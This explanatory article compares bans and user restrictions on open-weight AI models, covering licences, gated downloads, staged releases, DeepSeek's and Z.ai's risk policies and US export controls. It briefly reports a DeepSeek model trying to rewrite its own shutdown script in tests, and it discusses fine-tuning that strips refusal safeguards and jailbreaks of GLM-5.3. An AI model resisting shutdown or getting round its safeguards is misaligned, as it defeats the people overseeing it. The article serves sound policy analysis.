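# Restricting who can use open-weight AI models: how it differs from a ban, and whether it makes anyone safer

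## What is the difference between banning open-weight models and limiting who may use them?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it without going through the developer. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, because Anthropic keeps the weights to itself and users send their requests to a server. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over thirty countries and international bodies, estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

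A ban forbids an open-weight model to everyone, while a limit on users lets some people have it and keeps it from others. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building, but a criminal can retrain the same model to stop refusing requests. Governments and developers worried about criminal use can choose either a ban or a limit. The two fail in different ways, though newspapers and officials often use the same word for both.

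### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are a large file. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or half that if the user rounds each weight to one byte. To run the model locally, a user loads the file into the memory of a machine they control, and software on that machine does the arithmetic without sending any requests to Meta. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what people need before they can use a released model, lists privacy and a version that never changes among the benefits of running a model locally. It also notes that nobody can monitor what such a user does.

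Anyone who has the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. People do this to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, because developers usually use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and more fine-tuning can undo that training. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune models, which can weaken the safeguards too, sometimes unintentionally, but the host still runs the resulting model and can switch it off.

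Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see misuse or cut off the person responsible. It also cannot repair the model for everyone. A host can fix a flaw on its servers for every user at once, whereas people with a downloaded copy may never install the new version. Finally, the developer cannot take the model back. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person will look for a copy that somebody else has kept.

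A hosted model usually also has filters that check requests and answers. These are not in the weights, so whoever downloads the weights gets the model without them. In tests by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek took the missing filters into account in a risk policy that it published on 3 December 2026 and that was gone from its website a day later. The policy required the company to turn off service-level safeguards when testing any model it meant to publish, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

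### From hosted access to free download

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to treating them as the only two choices. Bengio and colleagues list seven options, from a model that outsiders cannot use at all to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Their list has no separate category for gated download, in which users can get the weights only after they accept terms, identify themselves or receive approval. Gated download belongs between hosted access and unrestricted download.

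| Arrangement | What the user gets | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Nothing | All of it |
| Hosted app | Answers, through a chat window or similar | Can monitor, filter, update and cut off |
| Hosted programming interface (API) | Answers, inside the user's own software | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the host's servers | The same, and can inspect the training examples |
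| Gated download | The file, after a check | Can turn applicants away; very little after that |
| Free download under a licence with conditions | The file | Can sue over breaches it hears about |
| Free download of weights, data and code without conditions | Everything | None |

The largest step in this range is from hosted fine-tuning to gated download. A developer can revoke a user's access to a hosted model at any time, but with a gated download it decides only once whether to give an applicant the file, and the applicant can then pass it on. Gates also vary widely in how many people they stop. A box to tick stops almost nobody, while a know-your-customer check, in which the supplier verifies the applicant's identity, may stop many. A developer can also widen access over time through a staged release, giving the model to successively larger groups and checking for trouble before each expansion.

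*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three parts: which piece of the model somebody gets, what that person may do with it, and which group the person belongs to. Access can therefore take many forms between having a model and not having it. For example, a government testing institute might receive a model's weights, while a university may only fine-tune the model through an API and the public may only chat with it.

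### Why the labels mislead

A release ban forbids anyone from publishing the weights of a model or class of models. A use ban forbids everyone in a country or sector from using a model, though its weights may stay available elsewhere. Restricted access allows only approved people to obtain or use the model.

Press coverage does not keep to these meanings. In July 2026, when the US government was considering how to keep American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a possible ban and earlier attempts at "de facto bans". Cooper (2026), in Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, used "restrict" for the same effort. "Restrict" is more accurate, because the ideas Axios listed, which included liability for American companies that host the models, procurement rules and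 public pressure on corporate users, would affect companies in the United States and leave the files available to the rest of the world. By November, officials were discussing a weaker measure that would neither ban the models nor limit who may use them. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that companies might only have to disclose that they use Chinese models.

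A rule worded as a limit can also turn out to be a ban, because a supplier that can't tell which users the rule covers has to refuse everybody or break the rule. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals only. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both for all customers, Americans included. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The halt lasted two weeks, after which the company got limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*.

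The phrase "restricted open-weight model" is confusing, because a model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense if only approved people can get the weights. For anyone outside the approved group, the restriction has the same effect as a ban on release. Such a model isn't open source either, since the most widely cited definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The European Union's AI Act gives some exemptions to open-source models, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that a licence doesn't qualify if it leaves out any one of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute. Many open-weight models also fail this stricter test. Llama's licence, for example, has conditions, though anyone can still get the weights. An article in the policy journal Just Security argues that export controls on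 open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, "destroying the core of open access".

A limit on users can either exclude a named group and allow everyone else, as a rule against corporate use does, or allow only a named group, such as a list of vetted laboratories. Because nobody can identify future criminals in advance, the first kind of rule will allow most of them to use the models. The second kind will exclude most of them, along with a great many people who meant no harm.

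### Five points at which a rule can apply

A developer trains a model and publishes its weights for download. Other companies then host it for paying customers, and people use it. A government can ban or limit any of these steps.

| Point | A ban | A limit on users | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody may train a model above a set level of capability | Only licensed developers may train one | Developers |
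| Publication | Nobody may publish the weights | The developer may give the weights to approved recipients, or to wider groups in stages | Developers |
| Download | Platforms must remove the file | Platforms give the file only to people who pass a check | Platforms such as Hugging Face |
| Hosting | No company may run the model for customers | Companies may run it for customers whose identity they have checked | Cloud and hosting companies |
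| Use | Nobody in the country may run the model | Certain groups, such as government offices or businesses, may not | Every user |

Official proposals usually combine several kinds of restriction. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed options including a prohibition on wide distribution of weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, limits on APIs and compulsory staged release. Only the prohibition is strictly a ban on publication. A White House framework on cooperation before a model's release did separate that stage from what happens afterwards. It states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and one of the outlet's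 interviewees called the use of Chinese models a separate fight over access and procurement.

The number of people who must obey grows sharply towards the bottom of the table. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a regulator can identify them all. A rule on use has to cover everyone with a computer, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey it. A regulator who wants few, visible targets will therefore prefer to act early.

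Once a model's weights are public, a rule on training or publication can affect its successors but not the model itself. A rule on downloads still inconveniences people who rely on the main platforms. Many people who use an open-weight model pay a company to run it instead of downloading it. That company can monitor requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a hosted model can. A rule on hosts therefore recovers some of the control that the developer gave up, for as long as users depend on hosts.

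### A test for any restriction

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on what share of dangerous users it stops, how many harmless users it shuts out, and how long it does each. Suppose *D* dangerous people want a model and a restriction stops a share *s* of them for *t* months. It then prevents *s* × *D* × *t* months of dangerous use. If it also shuts out *h* harmless users for *T* months, which may differ from *t*, it prevents *h* × *T* months of harmless use as well.

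Two hypothetical rules illustrate the difference. Suppose a million harmless people and 200 dangerous ones would use a new model over the next 24 months.

Under Rule A, one country bars its businesses from using a model that a foreign developer has published. Those businesses employ 250,000 of the harmless users. Of the 200 dangerous users, 160 live abroad and 38 live in the country but download the model at home. Only two depend on an employer's computers, and the rule stops them for the full 24 months.

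Under Rule B, the developer gives the model's weights only to vetted laboratories, where 20,000 of the harmless users work. The vetting keeps out 198 dangerous applicants but lets in two. After six months, a rival publishes an equally good model that anyone can download, and the restriction no longer matters to harmless or dangerous users.

| | Rule A: businesses barred | Rule B: vetted laboratories only |
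|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users stopped | 2 of 200 (1%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| Duration | 24 months | 6 months |
| Harmless users shut out | 250,000 | 980,000 |
| Months of dangerous use prevented | 48 | 1,188 |
| Months of harmless use lost | 6,000,000 | 5,880,000 |
| Harmless months lost for each dangerous month prevented | 125,000 | about 4,950 |

The two rules burden harmless users about equally, but Rule B prevents roughly 25 times as much dangerous use as the other rule. It still prevents only a quarter of all dangerous use, because the rival's model arrives so soon.

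The result depends heavily on how the restriction stops working. Suppose no rival appears, but one of the laboratories leaks the file after six months. Dangerous users take the leaked copy, but the rule stays in force, so law-abiding companies and universities remain shut out for all 24 months. The restriction then prevents about 19,800 months of harmless use for each month of dangerous use it prevents. If the leak comes after a week, the figure is about 515,000, and Rule B is much worse than Rule A.

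Offering a hosted version of the model would lower the original figure of 4,950. If 900,000 of the people whom Rule B shuts out could do their work just as well through a monitored service, only 80,000 would lose anything, and the figure would fall to about 400. This assumes that the host catches the dangerous customers, which is far from certain.

Counting dangerous users is a crude measure, because one competent group may be able to do more damage than the other 199 together. The test should instead measure the share of expected harm that a rule prevents, counting only the harm the model adds beyond existing tools, which is its marginal risk. The test also measures only protection against misuse, and a rule can have other purposes. Some American officials, for example, worry that Chinese models contain backdoors. If that is the danger, Rule A protects the businesses it covers, and its poor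 score here does not count against it.

### Availability and accessibility

In the invented figures, everyone who wants the model can run it, which is not true of a large model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish a model's availability (whether its developer has released it) from its accessibility (whether a given person can use it in practice). They divide accessibility into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (including whether the model works well in the user's language).

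The cost of hardware alone excludes most people from running the largest open-weight models. By one set of estimates, in early 2025 a user needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to run Llama 3.1 405B with each weight rounded to one byte. That cost about $200,000, not counting servers and electricity. At the original precision, the cost was at least $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the newer H200 chips, for about $256,000. But DeepSeek also released small models trained to imitate its larger ones, and the one with eight billion weights could run on a personal computer.

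Most people avoid this cost by paying for hosted access. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens of output from V3 at the time (a token is a word or part of one), so the price of the chips would have bought about 230 billion tokens. The point about hosting therefore matters a great deal in practice, because a user without a six-figure budget effectively has to use a large open-weight model through a host, though they can choose which one.

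In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk on the same research, Solaiman (2025) gave an example of a closed model that was more accessible than most open ones. The attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, which he could use through a text box without needing the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, was free for anyone to download but too expensive for many researchers to use.

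Cost and difficulty already limit who can use a downloadable model, but they filter people by money and skill, not intent. A state intelligence service can easily run one, while a doctoral student may not be able to. Under the three-part test, a restriction therefore deserves credit only for stopping dangerous users who could otherwise have run the model. If 150 of the 200 had neither the hardware nor the skill, and no host would serve them, closing the download would stop at most 50.

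That number tends to grow, because compression lets a model run on cheaper machines and free tools handle more of the setup. One capable person can also make a model easy for many others to use. Solaiman and colleagues cite applications that put a simple interface on image-generating models to make fake sexual pictures of real people. Both the users and the victims of these applications have included minors.

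## How do developers limit who can download a model?

A developer that wants to share a model's weights, but not with everyone, has five main tools. It can attach conditions to the licence, require people to fill in a form before downloading, approve applicants one by one, check who the applicants are, or release the model in stages. All five are voluntary, and developers often combine them.

| Tool | What somebody checks | Who checks | What the developer can do about a breach |
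|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Nothing before the download | Nobody | End the licence, and sue if it can find the user |
| Click-through gate | That the user has an account and accepted the terms | The hosting site's software | Block the account from later downloads |
| Manual approval | The answers on a form | The developer's staff | The same |
| Identity and institution check | Identity documents, or the applicant's employer | The developer, the hosting site or a hired company | The same, and complain to the employer or sue a person it can name |
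| Staged release | What each group of users finds or does | The developer | Delay or cancel the next stage |

Nothing in the last column can retrieve a model once someone has downloaded it. The tools mainly restrict access before the download, and they vary widely in how closely anyone checks the applicant.

### Licence terms

DeepSeek publishes most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone do anything with the file as long as they pass on the copyright notice. Other developers use the licence to exclude people. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Two months later, Meta published Llama 3.2 and withheld the licence for its image-reading versions from people living in the European Union and companies based there. The first condition kept the model from Meta's largest rivals,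 the second probably had to do with European regulation, and neither was aimed at criminals.

Meta's licences forbid certain uses, including developing weapons. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence and must delete the model. But Meta first has to learn of the breach and identify who is responsible, and the threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

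Licence terms work better on companies, which have lawyers and something to lose. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, set such a term in August 2026 when it published GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. Any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Everyone else may run the model, fine-tune it and build products on it. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, describes the licence as MIT, which wouldn't allow this condition. IT之家 was quoting Li Zixuan of Z.ai, so its version is more likely to be right.) The condition covers the big cloud companies, which could offer GLM-5.3 to millions of customers, but a criminal would rather use a small host that never checks its customers, which the condition doesn't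 cover.

### Gates on hosting sites

Hugging Face lets a developer gate a model, so that visitors must log in, accept the developer's terms and share their username and email address before downloading it. The developer can also add its own questions. By default, the site then grants access automatically, having verified only that the account exists. The developer still gets a list of the people who accepted, which it can use to warn them about a flaw later.

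With manual approval, the site holds each request until the developer's staff accept or reject it. Meta's form for Llama 3.1 asked for a name, date of birth, country, employer and job title. Applicants filled in these details themselves, and someone who lies about their employer will pass unless staff check.

Checking applicants takes staff time. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), on Hugging Face, showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Many of those will have come from the same people, or from software that downloads the file again each time it starts. Suppose only one download in ten came from a new applicant, and each check took ten minutes. Z.ai would have needed about 6,800 hours of work that month, or 43 full-time employees, to vet them all. A developer can vet a few thousand users of a specialised scientific tool, but with a popular general model it will be tempted to approve everyone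 who fills in the form.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model. In February it published a version with 124 million weights and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it worried about spam and fake news. It released two intermediate versions in May and August. In November it released the largest and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Selected research partners got the bigger versions early.

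Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by audience instead of by model size. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the model card, Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected" as it extended the model's training, although Axios noted that the company had deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay publishing weights before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

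For the first five days, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai opened the API on 19 August, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, and published the weights on the evening of 28 August, fourteen days after the partners first got access.

Z.ai described the fortnight as an additional, comprehensive safety evaluation. It also listed three protections, which ChinaTechNews summarised as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Z.ai's servers, so somebody who downloads the weights gets only the third, which turned out to be weak. In a test by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

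The partners' identities are less clear. Axios called them "selected", and Z.ai has called them "vetted", but neither account includes the criteria. More than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, had been testing real software with Z.ai since the previous model. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). Some of these teams may also have been among the early partners, though 吕 doesn't say so.

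The delay did very little to keep the weights from dangerous people. If a group of them wanted to use the weights for 24 months, a perfect two-week delay would prevent about 2% of that use. A staged release can be more useful than this because defenders can use the time to fix software flaws, which stay fixed for every later attacker. The developer may also discover a reason not to publish the weights.

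Two weeks is short for either purpose. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start and published on schedule. The evaluation may have found nothing that called for more time. But a stage is only a check if a bad result would stop the next one, and outsiders cannot tell whether one would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could no longer control how people changed or used the model.

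### DeepSeek's tiers

With its policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek tried to write down rules for every future release, whereas Z.ai's delay applied to only one model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the policy has been described as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open weights.

DeepSeek approves a hosted service and a publication of weights separately, so a model can qualify for one and not the other. For each, the company's staff assess four domains:

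- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself, and people being unable to correct it or shut it down

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article in the technology outlet 智东西, reports that in each domain DeepSeek's staff ask first what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They ask the second question because a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it shows no tendency to do so. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the staff run these tests without the filters on its servers.

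The staff then compare the model with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading closed models. They use the comparison to assign it one of three tiers in each domain, because a model that is unremarkable on average can still be the most dangerous in one area.

**L1** covers models weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model has passed its standard safety assessment.

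**L2** applies to a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. Staff must carry out a red-line analysis, which estimates how close the model comes to outcomes DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek must also complete the tests without server-side filters, consider a staged release, and apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication. An ethics committee must then explicitly approve publication.

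**L3** covers models that equal or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company records it internally. The committee has to approve these releases too.

刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who test a model organisationally separate from those who release it. This is better than letting a product team evaluate its own work, but every permanent committee member still works for a company that wants to publish its models.

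If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If it releases the model, the model card must confirm that the assessment took place, summarise the results and explain the decision. DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, so outsiders would have to take the margin on trust.

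### An imagined model

Suppose DeepSeek had finished a model, X, in September 2026. The table's reference scores for hacking are real and come from Z.ai's model card. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks. All the other numbers are invented, and in practice DeepSeek would use many tests in each domain.

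| Domain | X | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 61 | 54.4 | 78.0 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 58 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 73 | 55 | 70 | L3 |

DeepSeek might well offer X as a hosted service if its filters deal with the risks. To publish the weights, it would have to show a safety margin for loss of control, even though X is unremarkable in two of the other domains. Suppose the red-line analysis finds no such margin, so the staff retrain X and its score for loss of control falls to 50, which is L1.

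X is still in L2 for cyberattacks, so the staff do the red-line analysis for that risk, add safeguards and test the model without the server's filters. The committee decides on a staged release, and twenty security companies get the weights for a month. They report nothing alarming, and the committee approves publication. DeepSeek then puts the weights online under an MIT licence. Anyone can download them, including people whose accounts DeepSeek has closed for misusing the hosted version.

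The only part of this procedure that selected users was the month with the twenty companies, which the policy only asks DeepSeek to consider. The tiers mainly determine whether DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, rather than who gets them. The policy is therefore a conditional release ban that a company imposes on itself, with a small element of restricted access in L2. DeepSeek could add some selection through the licence, and 智东西 reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover the harms in all four domains. But the MIT licence doesn't forbid any use, so the company would have to attach separate terms or use a different licence for its riskier models.

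A model's tier can also change when other developers release stronger models. Suppose DeepSeek had left X unchanged, and by the following spring a rival had published an open-weight model that scored 75 for loss of control while the best closed models had reached 85. X, at 73, would drop from L3 to L1. The rationale is that X adds little marginal risk if people can already download something stronger. But if every developer reasons this way, each may publish models as risky as those of the least careful developer. DeepSeek's staff must record how much a release adds to cumulative risk as well as marginal risk, which might help the committee catch this problem, depending on how much weight it gives that entry.

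A second difficulty is that the three tiers are defined as if closed models were ahead. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, Z.ai's model card lists scores of 84.5 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and 83.8 for Fable 5, a closed one. If the committee used only that test, a new model that scored 84.0 would meet the conditions for both L1 (weaker than the best open-weight model) and L3 (stronger than the closed one). GLM-5.3 would have been L3 on CyberGym and L2 on ExploitBench when it came out. The committee chooses the test, and that choice can determine whether the public gets the weights.

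### The yellow zone

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Z.ai, allows for restricted access. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights for everyone. In the red zone, the model crosses a red line and the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers this only after publishing the weights, other people have to limit the damage.

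The yellow zone is for models whose risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take precautions. The developer might release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers and outside auditors, allow gated downloads for particular uses, or offer the model through an API while deciding whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues see the question more often as which of these channels suits the model than as whether to release it at all.

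A developer chooses a model's zone by weighing four factors: the settings in which people will run it, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The first three raise the risk, and the fourth determines how much risk society can bear. So a model that can attack hospital computers might be in the red zone this year and the yellow zone later, once hospitals have repaired their systems. Tse and colleagues call this a holistic judgement and offer no formula for it.

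They do specify how to measure what a model can do. A developer should measure the most that a skilled, well-funded team could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, rather than how it behaves at release. The threshold for danger should also be lower than for a hosted model, because a host can turn some customers away, while a published file reaches amateurs and professional teams at once, and the professionals can remove the safeguards and republish the model for the amateurs.

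This approach is stricter than DeepSeek's in one respect. Its zones are based on the harm itself, while DeepSeek's tiers are based on what rivals have already released, and a model in DeepSeek's L1 tier needs no red-line analysis. Tse and colleagues also compare models with rivals, but mainly to decide how much testing a model needs. A model above the closed frontier gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it gets a simplified evaluation. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases that each looked acceptable.

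In their framework, Tse and colleagues don't explain what makes a researcher "vetted", what documents an applicant would show, or who would hear an appeal. They expect know-your-customer checks to move from the developer to distribution platforms and to the companies that deploy the model. That would be a big change for a platform whose standard gate asks for an email address. Their example of choosing between channels is GLM-5.3. One of the two organisations behind the framework made that model, and it was available to everyone after two weeks.

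### Verified downloads and biological tools

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose releasing advanced general models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and on the safety the developer has demonstrated. Somebody has to decide who qualifies for any tier between a hosted service and an unrestricted download.

An identity check would deter people who need to stay anonymous and give the police a name to start with if a copy leaks. A check on the applicant's institution adds an employer who can confirm the project, sign a contract and discipline staff. Neither check reveals what the applicant intends to do. Both cover only the applicant, although anyone else with access to the same computer can copy the file.

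A developer could in theory build the check into the file. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting a model's weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step, possibly with the keys managed on the graphics chip. This would make it harder for an approved user to pass on a working copy. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a model near the frontier.

The best-known model with individually approved downloads is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind published its code in November 2024 but required users to request the weights through a form. DeepMind granted access at its sole discretion and aimed to answer within two or three working days. Only non-commercial organisations, such as universities and public research institutes, could use the weights, and only for non-commercial work. Users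 could share the weights within their own organisation but not outside it, and they couldn't use the model's predictions to train a competing model.

These terms separate companies from universities rather than dangerous users from safe ones, so they excluded a drug company's scientist with a spotless record but left a careless academic eligible. The motive was at least partly commercial, since Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with the technology. The exclusivity was also brief, because in the same month researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, a similarly accurate model that anyone could download and use commercially. AlphaFold 3's release still shows that a developer can process individual requests for weights within days when the users are mostly scientists at recognisable institutions.

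To keep a virus-design tool from terrorists, a developer would have to ask whether the applicant's institution has a biosafety committee that has approved the project, and whether the weights will stay on a machine from which the applicant can't copy them. A university can answer these questions about one of its virologists because it already supervises her laboratory work, but nobody is in a position to answer them about a freelance programmer who wants to download GLM-5.3.

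## Which laws could impose a ban or a limit on users?

Licences, gates and staged releases are voluntary, so a developer can still choose to publish for everyone. A government can compel developers, hosts or users, and the United States has seven main instruments for doing so: mandatory safety tests, export controls, the Entity List, sanctions, procurement rules, liability for hosts, and know-your-customer duties. Several of these are older than open-weight models and are poorly suited to free files on the internet. As of early December 2026, no federal law stopped anyone from publishing an open-weight model or private American companies from using a Chinese one.

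### Tests that can block a release

A government could require developers to submit powerful models for testing and forbid them to release any model that fails. This would be a release ban for that model, unless the government let the developer share it with approved partners, which would be restricted access.

The United States has a voluntary scheme. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design classified tests of hacking ability to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier plan had a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework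 for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model.

Developers may still find it hard to refuse. In late June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Critics objected that the government was choosing "trusted" companies unfairly and in secret. Open-weight developers seem to face no such pressure, because the programme apparently leaves out their models, both American and Chinese (MacCarthy, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state stop a release.

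Since nobody can recall published weights, the regulator would have to test an open-weight model before publication. An American regulator could enforce this requirement directly only against developers in its jurisdiction. If a Chinese developer skipped the test and published anyway, the regulator would have to act through the American platforms and hosts that carry the model.

### The 2025 export rule and its exemption for published weights

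Cremean (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, defines export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across the border. They bind the sender, who needs a government licence for certain items, recipients or purposes. This usually makes them a form of restricted access, since only licensed buyers get the item.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from a group of allied countries. Published weights were exempt. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises this exemption because it left most open development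 outside the controls. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download a better model anyway.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, including the category for weights. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule two days later.

Even without that rule, American export law has a general exemption for software and technology published without restrictions on further distribution. A developer who puts weights online for anyone to copy therefore has a good claim to the exemption, but one who gives them only to fifty vetted laboratories and forbids sharing does not. This rarely matters now because no category covers weights. But if the government brought back a category like 4E091 and kept the exemption, a developer would need licences to share weights with vetted foreign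 laboratories but not to publish them for everyone.

The government could also narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer make a gun. Posting one on the open internet now requires a licence, even though doing so makes the file public. The same change for powerful weights would turn export control into a release ban, because a developer can't limit a file on the open internet to Americans. The developer could still offer the file through a site that checked each downloader's nationality.

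Just Security points out that neither version would do much about criminals inside the United States, because giving a file to an American is not an export. Export controls also don't stop an American from downloading a file that a Chinese company has published. Khawam concludes that once weights are public, export controls can work only at chokepoints, the few places where somebody still controls access.

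### How a limit by nationality shut down Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, an export-control order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic had released both models three days before the order. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of partners working on cyberdefence.

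The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

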